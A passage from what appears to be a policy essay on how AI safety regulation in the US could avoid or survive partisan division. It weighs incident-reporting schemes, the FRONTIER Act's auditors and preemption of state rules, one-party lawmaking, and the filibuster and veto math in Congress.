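Miller, a conservative Republican, appeals to voters instead, urging fellow conservatives not to let Washington elites form their opinions on AI for them, according to WXXI News' *The dangers of AI partisanship*. He has a potential audience, since in October half of the Republicans outside Trump's core following disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But people follow politicians on unfamiliar subjects partly because they lack the time to study those subjects, and Miller's appeal doesn't give them more time.

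Miller may be more persuasive simply because he is a conservative who disagrees with the president. Tucker Carlson warned about the virus early and his viewers became cautious earlier, which is evidence that a trusted voice on the same side can change behavior.

Campaign donors could also help prevent a split or make one more likely. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argues in *The Flood* that money for AI safety should go to candidates across the political spectrum, because narrow and visible spending provokes opponents.

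### Incident reports that both parties can check

California, New York and the European Union already require some AI developers to report incidents. The forum post proposes a federal reporting law, yearly briefings for politicians of both parties, and a confidential database modeled on the one pilots use to report safety problems.

Daily death counts did not produce agreement in 2020, and that October Trump claimed doctors were inflating them for money. So the party that distrusts a report needs some way to check it. The FRONTIER Act would provide part of that check through auditors independent of the developers. The Government Accountability Office would report every year to committees in both chambers on whether the auditors were really independent of the industry.

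Companies will probably report incidents more candidly if the public can't see their reports, but then the public also couldn't check a politician's claim that officials had invented an incident. Congress could give committee members and staff from both parties access to the full reports and publish a summary, much as its intelligence committees handle secret material.

Who receives the reports matters as well. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. If Republicans aren't involved in such requests, they could dismiss the reports as Democratic campaign material.

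### The case for accepting a party fight

Some people who want strict AI rules think avoiding conflict is the wrong aim, because agreement can mean weak rules. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the White House's legislative framework. AP's list of the framework's aims includes protecting children, holding down electricity costs and preventing censorship, but not keeping control of advanced AI.

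The FRONTIER Act goes further, but it would also stop states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting requirements on developers, according to BillTrack50. If a later Congress or president weakened the federal rules, states could not easily fill the gap.

Working with one party may also be the only way to pass a law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Democrats increased their governorships to 30 and took full control of six more states, where they need no Republican votes. A reader of *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that the left already includes many people who fear extinction, and that seeking support from the right means working with people who ignore both present and future harms.

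Partisan laws can last, too. No Republican in Congress voted for the final Affordable Care Act in 2010, and it survived when Republicans held the presidency and both houses in 2017. AI rules might also withstand party hostility better than health measures did, because a rule for advanced AI needs the compliance of only a few companies, while a vaccination campaign needs the cooperation of millions of people.

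A public fight might even change the other party's position. A group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt development of the most advanced AI. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that once the position of politicians who want no limits breaks, "it's going to break dramatically".

### How strong that case is

Neither party is likely to be able to pass an AI law alone before 2029. Democrats will have 56 senators, 4 too few to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 more votes in the Senate, for a total of 67, and about 31 more in a full House, for a total of 290. They could attach AI rules to a must-pass spending or defense bill, but Trump could threaten to veto that too.

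The survival of the Affordable Care Act offers only limited encouragement for AI safety rules. The act lasted partly because repeal would have taken health coverage from millions of people. In 2017, Republicans did undo the penalty on individuals who went without insurance. An AI safety rule has no comparable group of beneficiaries, since nobody can point to the disaster it prevented.

A president who opposed an AI law could also leave it in place but refuse to use it. The commerce secretary, who works for the president, would decide whether to issue the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. A law that only Democrats supported could therefore fail in a crisis under a Republican administration.

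Rules that both parties support don't have to be weak, either. Although its questions made agreement easy, the AI Policy Institute's June poll still suggests that Congress is more cautious about strict rules than Republican voters are.

The argument for acting through one party is much stronger in the states. States can bind developers without waiting for Congress, and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 suggests that Congress would struggle to override their laws. Democrats could pass strict state testing and reporting laws while seeking Republican votes in Congress for the emergency powers, which a president of either party might need.
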